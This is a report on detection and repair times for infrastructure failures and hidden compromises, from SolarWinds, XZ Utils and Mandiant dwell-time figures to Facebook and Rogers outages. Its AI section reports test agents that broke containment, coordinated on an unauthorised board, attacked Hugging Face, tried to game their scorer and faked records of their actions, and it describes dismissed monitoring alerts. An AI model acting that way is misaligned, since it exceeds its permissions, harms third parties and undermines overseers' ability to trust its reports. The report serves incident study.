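The harder test has been Ukraine's electricity grid, which Russia began bombing systematically in October 2022. On 23 November that year, strikes cut off nearly 12 million customers, by President Zelensky's count, and two days later about 6 million were still without power. More strikes followed in December, but engineers were able to meet demand by the spring, and Ukraine began exporting electricity again in April 2023. They had replacement equipment from abroad and a connection to the European grid, which strikes on Ukrainian power stations couldn't shut down.

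Then in the spring of 2024, new strikes took out about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly half the country's peak demand the previous winter, and rolling blackouts returned.

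## How long do hidden compromises of shared software go unnoticed?

CrowdStrike's customers knew within minutes that something was wrong, and so did Maersk's staff when NotPetya reached them. But an intruder who wants to spy, or to wait for a better moment, tries to keep everything working. Customers who install the compromised software see it working normally, so they have nothing to report.

Security specialists use *dwell time* to mean the time an intruder spends inside a system before being discovered. Even the compromise behind NotPetya went unnoticed for about ten weeks before the attack. The security firm ESET found that the attackers had first hidden code in an update to the Ukrainian tax software in April 2017.

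### SolarWinds

The American company SolarWinds makes Orion, a program for monitoring and managing networks. Intruders added a *backdoor*, a hidden way in, to Orion's updates. The American and British governments later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *SolarWinds Compromise* (2023).

The dates below come mostly from SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* and the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*.

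| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2019 or earlier | Intruders get into SolarWinds' systems |
| October 2019 | They test whether they can insert code into an Orion release |
| 20 February 2020 | They start inserting the backdoor |
| March to June 2020 | SolarWinds sends out the altered updates |
| June 2020 | The intruders remove their code from SolarWinds' systems |
| 12 December 2020 | The security firm FireEye tells SolarWinds about the backdoor |
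| 14 and 15 December 2020 | SolarWinds issues repaired versions |

The backdoor existed for 296 days before SolarWinds knew of it, and the intruders had been inside the company for nearly two years.

Investigators took months to work out even that much. When FireEye announced its discovery, it thought the campaign might have begun in spring 2020. In January 2021 SolarWinds dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019. By May it had found signs of intruders at least nine months before the October test, but it still didn't know exactly when or how they had got in.

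Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an altered update, but SolarWinds estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them. Some customers never installed the update, and others ran it on a server with no internet connection. Among the rest, the intruders seem to have picked only a few valuable targets.

This restraint helped them stay hidden. Suppose each customer they broke into had a 1 per cent chance of noticing and understanding what had happened (an invented figure). The chance that at least one would do so is about 63 per cent with 100 victims and almost 100 per cent with 18,000.

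The US Department of Justice came close to discovering the compromise in late May 2020. It noticed a server with a trial version of Orion communicating with an unfamiliar outside system, according to Wired reporting quoted in Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (2023). The department didn't realise how serious this was, and the operation went on for another six months.

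FireEye found the backdoor by investigating a suspicious phone registration. Its employees registered their phones so that they could confirm their logins from outside the office. On 10 November 2020, an analyst checking a routine alert about a new phone noticed that it had no phone number. The employee it was registered to had not registered it. FireEye took about a month to follow the intruders' trail back to its Orion server.

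The same group had also broken into other networks by different means. Longreads' *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply Chain Hack Ever* (2023) quotes Wired's account of a victim whose investigators had removed the intruders, who then returned through a backdoor they had planted three years earlier and not used until then.

### XZ Utils

Most versions of Linux include XZ Utils, a set of free programs for compressing data. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained them for years in his spare time. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him small improvements. The following spring, several other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and pressed him to accept help. Nobody has linked these accounts to real people.

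Jia Tan was publishing new versions of XZ Utils by March 2023, and on 24 February 2024 published one with a backdoor. The backdoor would have let anyone with the matching key run commands on many Linux servers over the internet.

The new version went into test editions of Debian, Fedora and other Linux distributions, where enthusiasts and developers try software before it goes into the stable editions that companies use. In late March, Jia Tan asked Ubuntu, whose next long-term edition was due on 25 April, to adopt the latest version.

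Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was running speed tests on a test edition of Debian. He noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and he remembered odd error messages from a few weeks earlier. He traced both problems to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March, 34 days after the backdoor's release. The makers of the affected editions quickly went back to older versions of XZ Utils.

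Nobody knows how many computers had the backdoor, but nearly all of them were running test editions, and no victims have been identified. Releasing software in a test edition first is a kind of staged rollout, and here it limited the backdoor's spread, although none of the routine checks caught it.

The 34 days don't include the more than two years that Jia Tan spent earning trust. Inspecting that earlier work would probably have revealed little, because most of it seems to have been genuine. Christiano has the same worry about AI systems that behave well as long as doing so wins them influence.

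### Two newer cases

Notepad++ is a free text editor for Windows with millions of users. In June 2025 intruders broke into the company that hosted its website and began sending selected users to a false source of updates. Several organisations later traced break-ins to the editor. Its developer, Don Ho, wrote in February 2026 that the intruders had kept some access for about six months, until 2 December, and that researchers suspected a Chinese state group.

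In March 2026, by contrast, criminals published two versions of LiteLLM, a tool developers use to connect their programs to AI models, that contained code to steal passwords. A mistake made the code start copy after copy of itself. A developer whose computer ran out of memory looked for the reason, and the altered versions were gone within hours.

The difference probably comes from what the intruders wanted. Thieves after as many passwords as possible gain little by waiting, while spies interested in a few organisations can leave everyone else alone.

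### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023 Microsoft reported that Volt Typhoon, a group it linked to the Chinese state, had been breaking into American infrastructure since mid-2021. American agencies reported in February 2024 that the group had kept access to some victims for at least five years. The victims included communications, energy, transport and water organisations. China denies involvement.

The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war, partly because many of its targets had little worth spying on. The group broke into each organisation separately rather than through one shared product, so a single repair can't remove it from all of them.

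A small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, learned from the FBI in November 2023 that intruders were in its network. The industrial security firm Dragos found that they had been there for more than 300 days.

### Fourteen days

Dwell-time statistics cover many more cases than these. The best-known come from Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins for clients. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for 2025. The table's earlier figures come from past reports, as cited by Intelligent CIO Europe, eWeek's *Breach Detection Time Is Dropping, FireEye Finds* (2015), CISO MAG, Google Cloud and SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026).

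| Year | Median dwell time |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 days |
| 2014 | 205 days |
| 2015 | 146 days |
| 2017 | 101 days |
| 2018 | 78 days |
| 2020 | 24 days |
| 2022 | 16 days |
| 2023 | 10 days |
| 2024 | 11 days |
| 2025 | 14 days |

Some of this fall is real progress. In 2025, 52 per cent of victims discovered the break-in themselves, up from 31 per cent in 2014. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, these victims took a median of about nine days in 2025, and those who heard from an outsider took 25. The article gives 11 days as the 2024 figure for outside notice, but that was the median for all cases. *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) gives 26 days, so the median for outside notice hardly changed.

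Some of the fall in detection time, however, comes from ransomware gangs, which have to announce themselves to get paid. In 2025 the attackers were the first to tell the victim in 44 per cent of Mandiant's ransomware cases. In 2024 the median time to detection was only five days when the attacker gave notice.

Security Boulevard's *Reading the Mandiant M-Trends 2024* (2024) quotes Mandiant as attributing the 2023 drop in detection time to ransomware growing from 18 to 23 per cent of cases. The post remarks that detection improved because attackers revealed themselves a bit more often.

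In an invented example, investigators handle nine spying cases in one year, discovered after 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90 days. The median time to discovery is 50 days. The next year brings nine identical cases plus four ransomware attacks, each discovered after five days when the attackers demand payment. The median drops to 30 days, although spying is discovered no faster than before.

The small share of ransomware cases in 2025, only 13 per cent of Mandiant's investigations, may have helped raise the median time that intrusions went unnoticed. But Mandiant attributes the rise to spying and to North Koreans who get remote jobs under false identities. The median was 122 days for each of those two groups. Intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a backdoor placed on network equipment that security software can't monitor, went unnoticed for an average of 393 days.

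An intruder can do a great deal even in 14 days. Mandiant employees who break into clients' networks as a test need only five to seven days on average to reach their goals, according to Google Cloud.

### The intrusions nobody finds

Mandiant can measure only discovered intrusions. If the undiscovered ones last longer than most of these, the true median is higher than 14 days, by an amount that depends on what share go undiscovered. If one intrusion in three is never discovered, the median for all intrusions is the 75th percentile of the discovered ones. If half or more are never discovered, the median intrusion has no discovery date.

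The published median for how long compromises go unnoticed is probably too low, given the long-lasting cases that have come to light. Some undiscovered intruders presumably take what they want in a day and leave, though, and including them would lower the median.

Better detection can also make the statistic look worse. The median in Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 106 to 175 days in the report for 2017. Stuart McKenzie, a Mandiant executive, said this was partly good news because investigators were uncovering more old intrusions that had lasted several hundred days (Bisson, 2018).

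Missing records also make it harder to tell when a compromise began. Many organisations keep their computers' activity logs for only 90 days, and Kutscher (2026) warns in *M-Trends 2026* that this can leave them unable to tell how a year-long intrusion started. Investigators then have to date the intrusion from the earliest surviving trace, as SolarWinds did before it found older evidence.

### Ten thousand times longer

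The median detection time in the cloud outages compared earlier was two minutes, though only three providers published one. Dwell times are enormous by comparison:

| Hidden intrusion | Time before discovery | Multiple of two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant's median, 2025 | 14 days | about 10,000 |
| Median for spying, 2025 | 122 days | about 88,000 |
| SolarWinds backdoor | 296 days | about 213,000 |
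| BRICKSTORM, average | 393 days | about 283,000 |

Even against the 20 minutes that Microsoft may have needed in November 2026, Mandiant's median is about 1,000 times longer.

These ratios exaggerate how much better people are at noticing accidents, because detection time in an outage starts when the harm starts, while dwell time starts when the intruder gets in. An intruder getting in corresponds to a fault entering the software, so dwell time is better compared with the fault's dormant period.

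On that comparison, the gap between outage faults and spies nearly disappears. Among the five outage faults with a known dormant period, the median is Microsoft's, which lay dormant for 104 to 134 days. Spies' median dwell time, 122 days, falls within that range. This suggests that people aren't much better at finding harmless-looking mistakes than at finding spies, but five cases are too few to show that the two periods are equal, and both figures leave out faults and intrusions that nobody has found yet.

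An ordinary event, such as a customer changing a setting, sets off a dormant fault, usually on many machines at once, and everyone learns of it. A hidden intruder can choose when to act, or use the access at one organisation while keeping it secret at the others. But if the intruder decides to destroy things, as at Maersk, the victims notice about as quickly as they notice a crash. A long dwell time therefore measures how long an attacker has to prepare, but is weak evidence of how quickly people would notice an open attack.

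People can also discover a compromise before it does any harm. As far as anyone knows, nobody had used the XZ backdoor when Freund found it, and Volt Typhoon had not switched anything off.

### One person who looked twice

XZ Utils gives some grounds for optimism about hidden threats. Someone spent more than two years gaining control of the project, and was exposed because a developer noticed logins taking half a second longer. The skilled spies who broke into FireEye were discovered after they registered a phone to an employee's account. In both cases, the steps needed to use the access left traces that the disguise did not hide. Intruders can leave fewer traces only by giving up some of their access. Those behind the SolarWinds compromise could have entered thousands of networks but entered fewer than 100.

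This argument has some force, because defenders don't need to know what to look for. Freund wasn't looking for a backdoor, and the developer with the frozen computer wasn't looking for stolen passwords. When thousands of people use a piece of software, it is also more likely that someone curious will come across an intrusion.

Every known case is one where the concealment failed. A backdoor that didn't slow down logins would not have caught Freund's attention, and it would not appear in any list of discoveries. The known cases show that small mistakes can expose skilled intruders, but not how often skilled intruders avoid such mistakes.

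Someone who notices something odd still has to find the cause. Freund had the skill and time to trace the delay, and he could read the source code of most of the software involved. The Justice Department noticed strange traffic from its Orion server while SolarWinds was still sending out altered updates. It brought in Mandiant and asked SolarWinds about the server, but SolarWinds' engineers could not find a fault in their code.

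## How quickly has misbehaviour by AI systems themselves been noticed and stopped?

An AI model can be a shared component too, because all the users of a service like ChatGPT or Claude rely on a few models run by one company. When a model stopped answering, people noticed within minutes. They took days or weeks to notice when a model's answers got worse, and in 2026 some victims of AI agents learned what had happened only months later.

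### When Claude stopped answering

Anthropic's model Claude had several outages in August 2026, which Haranas counts together as one of the year's ten biggest. IsDown, a service that copies companies' status pages, recorded these five:

- On 3 August several models returned errors. Engineers had a fix after about 38 minutes, and the incident ended after about 1.4 hours, according to IsDown's *Error rates across multiple models* (2026).
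- On 4 August people had trouble logging in and getting answers for about 1.2 hours, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026).
- The same day one model, Claude Sonnet 5, failed separately. IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) puts the fix at 12 minutes and the end at 43.
- On 5 August errors on four models lasted about 7 hours, although Anthropic found the cause early, according to IsDown's *Degraded performance of multiple models* (2026).
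- On 20 August several models failed for about 30 minutes, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors on requests to multiple models* (2026).

The median duration is 1.2 hours. These durations come from machine-written summaries, which probably count from Anthropic's first notice rather than from the first errors. IsDown's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) gives both times for an earlier outage, on 29 May. Errors ran from 18:16 to 18:42 UTC and Anthropic posted its notice at 18:35, so detection took at most 19 minutes and containment about 7 more. Anthropic closed the incident at 19:12, so measuring from notice to closing gives an outage of 37 minutes, though errors occurred only in the first seven.

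Another outage, on 24 August, hit several Claude products together. Of the complaints to the website Downdetector, 41 per cent concerned the programming tool Claude Code, 31 per cent the chat service and 19 per cent the app, according to Outlook Business' *Claude users reported problems across Chat, Code, the app and API*. A programmer who lost Claude Code therefore couldn't count on the chat service as a fallback. Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude through their own clouds. IsDown listed only Anthropic's own services as affected on 3 and 4 August, so customers with an Amazon or Google cloud account may have been able to switch. Others could use a rival's model or do the work themselves, but Downdetector's figures don't show how many did either.

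### A flattering update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and sometimes urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million active users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025), and many complained. Some reported that the model supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

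OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that by Sunday 27 April staff were sure something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions, which removed much of the harm, and on Monday they started a rollback that took about 24 hours. Detection therefore took about three days, containment some hours, and restoration about two days more. No customer had to repair anything, unlike after the CrowdStrike crash, because the model runs on computers that OpenAI controls.

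The update had passed OpenAI's pre-release tests, but none of them measured flattery. A small group of users tried the update first and seemed to like it, which counted in its favour. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more of the high-scoring ones. For this update it had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had limited flattery.

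That trial was a staged rollout, but it measured whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery. A longer trial might only have strengthened the case for release. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later described this as "the wrong call".

### Three faults in Claude at once

In August and September 2025, three separate faults made Claude's answers worse. The dates in the table come from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

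| Fault | Began | Removed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for a different purpose | 5 August | 4 September | 30 days |
| Stray foreign characters and obvious coding errors in answers | 25 August | 2 September | 8 days |
| The most likely next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another | 9 to 18 days |

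The routing fault at first affected 0.8 per cent of requests to the model Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong server.

Users were complaining by early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Detecting the routing fault therefore took about three to four weeks, and removing it took another four to ten days.

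Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its test scores hardly moved. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different computers, so the complaints looked random. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

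A calculation with invented numbers shows how a test could miss the fault. Suppose Claude normally answers 80 per cent of a 1,000-question test correctly, but only 40 per cent of the questions sent to the wrong server. If 0.8 per cent of questions are misrouted, the expected score falls by about 0.3 points, while chance typically moves it by about 1.3 points between runs. The test would need about 62,500 questions before the drop was twice the size of the chance variation. If 16 per cent are misrouted, the score falls by 6.4 points, which would be easy to notice. The fault may not have affected Anthropic's tests at all, since the company promised afterwards to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

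A workaround that engineers added for a related problem in December 2024 had hidden the third fault. They removed the workaround in August 2025, believing they had fixed the underlying cause, and exposed a deeper error in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code for its chips.

Anthropic also declared two of the faults resolved too early. Its status page listed them as resolved by 9 September, as quoted by Willison (2025), but three days later the company announced in *Model output quality* (2025) that one of them had affected another model, Opus 3.

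### The attack on Hugging Face

An *AI agent* is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task with little or no supervision. In July 2026 OpenAI was running agents through ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of the agents' usual safeguards to see their full ability, and it meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

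*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The investigators came from METR, which studies what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

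OpenAI published its own timeline, in UTC, which supplies most of these dates:

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; an OpenAI team notices some of this at around the same time |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of an internal OpenAI system |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
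| 5 July | OpenAI takes the system offline after the agents' activity has made it fail |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first extract internal information from Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert about its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the test runs |
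| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

The agents obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its account, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions, the last at 14:14 on 13 July. Detection and containment together therefore took less than 58 hours from the first theft of information. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to an AI system that sorts security warnings, but doesn't record when anyone first knew of the attack. The attack ran over a weekend, and the company has since arranged for serious warnings to reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that this warning took longer.

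Hugging Face was only partly responsible for ending the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators classed as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, though they suspect some outside process killed them. By the time Hugging Face revoked the agents' access, most of the activity had died down.

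OpenAI took much longer. Its alert of 19 July came 8 days and 7 hours after the first theft and concerned activity inside OpenAI. Two days earlier, the company had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and was told they had already been cancelled.

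OpenAI first tried to stop the runs five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. While it investigated, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. The attack on Hugging Face was over by then, but this one was still under way, and the defenders' position was getting worse.

### An alert that changed nothing

OpenAI could have acted much sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or didn't act on, and the company concedes that some could have triggered an earlier response.

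The clearest example is the alert of 27 June, which came less than 28 hours after the agents gained administrator control. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the system as a message board, but the on-call staff then let the run continue. OpenAI took eight days to shut down the compromised system and 22 to begin stopping ExploitGym. Incident response leaders did not understand what the message board meant even after the failure in early July.

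A test of hacking ability will produce some alarming activity, which probably made the alert easier to dismiss. Knight's staff similarly ignored automatic emails that they had never treated as warnings. OpenAI says the monitoring it uses in its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, but the test ran without it.

Stopping the models took several more steps. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work with the family of research models chiefly responsible. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more version, which it had not identified at first. That was nine days after OpenAI realised that its agents were involved, even though the models were on its own computers. OpenAI is letting models back into use one task at a time, under tighter restrictions.

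### Victims who learned months later

In another case, an OpenAI agent opened files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. OpenAI may have noticed sooner.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had been responsible for breaches dating back to April. The disclosure came 91 to 120 days after the earliest breach, depending on the day in April. That is far longer than the 14 days that human intruders typically go unnoticed, according to Mandiant's figures.

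The table sets these times beside the others. A dash marks an interval that can't be worked out from the dates given here.

| Case | First harm to detection | Detection to containment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude outage, May 2026 | at most 19 minutes | about 7 minutes |
| Flattering GPT-4o, April 2025 | about 3 days | some hours |
| Claude routing fault, August 2025 | 3 to 4 weeks | 4 to 10 days |
| Agents in OpenAI's internal system, June 2026 | less than 28 hours | 8 days, but agents were back online 3 days later |
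| Hugging Face attack, as seen by Hugging Face | less than 58 hours, including containment | – |
| Hugging Face attack, as seen by OpenAI | 8 to 9 days | the attack was already over |
| Medicare files, June 2026 | at most 84 days | – |
| Anthropic's breaches, from April 2026 | at most 91 to 120 days | – |

These are the cases that companies chose or were forced to describe. By the summer of 2026, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants AI companies to track such incidents systematically and to let outsiders lead or review inquiries into the worst ones.

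### What the agents were after

The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, so the investigators could read why they acted as they did. Many had been given impossible tasks. ExploitGym asks an agent to break into a program through one particular flaw, and its makers estimate that in 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks that flaw can't be used to break in. Agents given such a task looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway.

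The agents soon worked out the answers they were supposed to find, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. They broke into Hugging Face hoping that data there would show how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues concluded that learning this, more than stealing answers, was the main motive for the attack. OpenAI did not in fact check how the agents got their answers.

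The transcripts show that agents recognised the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined because they expected it to help the others. This contradicts an early account in Fortune (2026), which suggested that the models didn't know they were hacking. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the test, so at most about 6 per cent ever used the board.

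Some agents also tried to falsify the record of what they had done. At least a fifth showed an interest in doing so, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked actions, all of them small trials. In the reasoning that the investigators read, the agents always meant to fool the scorer, not people. But whatever the motive, a falsified record can mislead anyone who later relies on it to find out what happened.

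The attack was closer to defection than to a malfunction, since the agents knowingly broke the rules of their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". But the attack fell well short of a bid for power. The agents sought access to other computers because they thought it would help them pass the test. Their interest in Hugging Face dropped when they found nothing useful there about the scorer. When Hugging Face locked them out, one agent thought the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and data it hosts.

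The motive is only partly reassuring. On 19 July agents running a different model found material left over from the earlier break-in and used it to regain administrator control of OpenAI's system. They too were only trying to complete a test, but they ended up with the access a power-seeking system would try to get. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she personally considered the incident "a major warning shot". OpenAI concluded that its models' training had failed as much as its security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

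OpenAI set the inquiry's scope and could remove non-public information from the report. The three investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts to read, so they used AI agents for most of this work. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught no lies but could not rule them out. They also had no mandate to ask whether the agents in the attack would have done something worse in other circumstances.

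## What does repair depend on that a deliberate opponent could take away?

OpenAI could stop its agents because the models ran on its own computers, and investigators could work out what happened because the agents had written down their reasoning. Recoveries from ordinary outages relied on similar advantages. The table lists eight, each with a case where it held and one where it at least partly failed.

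| Condition | Held | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| The fault is visible | CrowdStrike: computers crashed at once | SolarWinds: nobody recognised the backdoor for 296 days |
| The fault doesn't change in response to the repair | Fastly: the bug did no more harm once engineers disabled one customer's settings | Kyivstar: attackers tried again during the recovery |
| An earlier working version exists and people trust it | Cloudflare, November 2025: staff put back an older file | Microsoft 365: the usual rollback couldn't quickly undo a fix several months old |
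| Repairers can reach the machines | Ukraine, 2015: staff drove to the substations | Facebook, 2021 |
| Tools and messages don't run on the failed system | Microsoft 365: Teams chats mostly kept working | Rogers, 2022 |
| Measurements are truthful | Cloudflare, July 2019: data from a live machine ruled out an attack | OpenAI's agents: some faked records of their actions |
| Enough people know how to do the work | Maersk: about 10,000 outside helpers | Cloudflare, July 2019: few staff had practised the emergency login |
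| The rest of the world can help | Knight Capital: rivals took its orders and investors rescued it | Rogers, in part: many phones couldn't use rival networks for emergency calls |

### Facebook, October 2021

Facebook's data centres exchange data over a private network called the backbone. On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, someone issued a command meant to check the backbone's available capacity, but it cut every connection in the network. A program that audits such commands should have stopped it but had a bug, according to the company's account, which Data Center Frontier's *Facebook* (2021) quotes.

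A safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites answer DNS lookups for its web addresses. A site that can't reach the data centres stops announcing itself to the rest of the internet, on the assumption that its own connection is bad. With the backbone down, every site did this at once, so nobody could find the DNS servers even though they were still running.

Engineers would normally have connected to the data centres remotely, over the network that had failed. Facebook reported that its *out-of-band* access, a separate route for emergencies, was down too. The loss of DNS also broke many of the internal tools engineers would have used to find the fault. According to news reports cited by Communications of the ACM, staff also couldn't log in to the company's work and messaging tools.

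Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, where getting through the security procedures and starting work on the servers took extra time. Fox Business' *Facebook employees' badges not allowing them in buildings amid outage*, relaying the New York Times, reported that some employees' digital badges had stopped working and that security engineers couldn't get into the server areas. Facebook didn't say how much of the delay was due to problems with door access.

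The engineers also had to turn everything back on carefully. Electricity use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return to normal could have endangered the electrical systems.

One command removed remote access, the emergency route and the diagnostic tools, because all three depended on the same network. An attacker with the same access could have done as much damage and then interfered with the repair.

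### Rogers, July 2022

Nine months later the Canadian company Rogers lost its mobile, home phone and internet services nationwide, cutting off more than 12 million customers. Canada's telecoms regulator, the CRTC, had the consultancy Xona Partners investigate. CRTC's *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024) is unusually detailed, though many passages are blacked out.

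Rogers was upgrading its core network, the central routers that carry all its traffic, in seven phases. During the sixth, staff tidying up the settings of some outer routers deleted a filter that limited how much routing information (directions for where to send traffic) reached the core. The core routers then received more than they could process and crashed. An overload limit would have prevented the failure, but the core routers had none.

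Rogers rated the project as high risk when it began. The rating formula took earlier successes into account, so by the sixth phase the rating had fallen to "low" and nobody had to test the change in a laboratory first.

The times below are in Eastern Daylight Time.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 04:43 | Staff delete the filter; the core starts failing within two minutes |
| 06:00 | Rogers' technology chief tells rivals Bell and TELUS of the outage and warns of possible cyberattacks |
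| 06:50 | Staff reach the network operations centre |
| 08:39 | Rogers notifies the operators of the 9-1-1 emergency service |
| 08:54 | Rogers first tells its customers, on Twitter |
| About 09:40 | Rogers sends rivals' SIM cards to its remote sites |
| About 19:00 | Engineers identify the cause |
| 9 July, 07:00 | The outage ends, after a gradual restoration |

Finding the cause of the Rogers outage took about 14 of the 26 hours. The network that engineers used to manage the equipment ran on the core network, so it failed too. The operations centre had no backup connection from another company, so staff had to travel to the routers. They also relied on Rogers for their own phones and internet, which made it hard to assemble the response team.

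At first the engineers had no error logs from the crashed routers. Rogers had made several changes that night, and two looked like possible causes, so it was hard to decide which to undo. Technicians began with the core routers, which had crashed, although the mistake was in the outer ones. Experts from the routers' manufacturers weren't actively involved in the early stages.

Customers had trouble making emergency calls. A phone that loses its own network can usually make one through another company's, but many phones didn't switch because Rogers' radio masts were still transmitting. Some calls got through on older parts of Rogers' network, and some newer phones found a rival's signal.

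Rogers has since built a separate management network, with backup links from other providers, and given its incident teams a second way to communicate. The consultants judged these and its other changes satisfactory.

### When removing the cause isn't enough

Even after Rogers knew the cause, it let phones reconnect only gradually, because millions of them registering at once could have overloaded the network again. It had learned this from an outage in April 2021.

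The Microsoft 365 gateways that failed again after each restart were in a metastable failure, as described earlier. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) gave engineers a common framework for such failures. Brooker (2021) recommended the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because specialists in control systems, health care and operations research already knew the problem well.

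A common cause is the *retry*, in which a program that gets no response in time sends its request again. This is sensible if one message was lost but harmful if the server is already overloaded. The first three rows of the table follow an example in *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022), and the last three add a recovery with invented numbers. All figures are requests per second.

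| Stage | New requests | Retries | Total load | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 700 | 0 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Other work slows the servers | 700 | 700 | 1,400 | 600 |
| The other work ends | 700 | 700 | 1,400 | 1,000 |
| Engineers turn away 300 new requests | 400 | 400 | 800 | 1,000 |
| The queue clears and retries stop | 400 | 0 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Engineers let everyone back in | 700 | 0 | 700 | 1,000 |

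In the third row, the original cause is gone and the servers are as fast as before, yet they stay overloaded. They can process 1,000 requests a second, but the queue is so long that most answers arrive after the requesting program has timed out. The work is wasted, and the program sends the request again.

If *D* is the number of new requests, *r* the number of times a program retries and *C* the capacity, the servers can recover without help only if

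*D* × (1 + *r*) < *C*

With one retry and a capacity of 1,000 requests a second, a service can recover by itself only if *D*, the number of new requests a second, is below 500. At 700, it works well until something disturbs it, and then can't recover by itself. With three retries the limit falls to 250.

Companies run their systems above this limit because it is cheaper. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. A *cache*, a store of recent answers, can handle 90 per cent of requests, so the two together can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times what it can handle.

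Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 public outage reports and identified 21 metastable failures, though the reports often lacked detail and the researchers had to use their judgement about which to include. Retries kept more than half of these failures going. They most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one lasted over three days. At least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable failures. Engineers usually recovered by reducing the load, as in the table's fourth row. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes modelling tools that would let engineers predict when a service is vulnerable.

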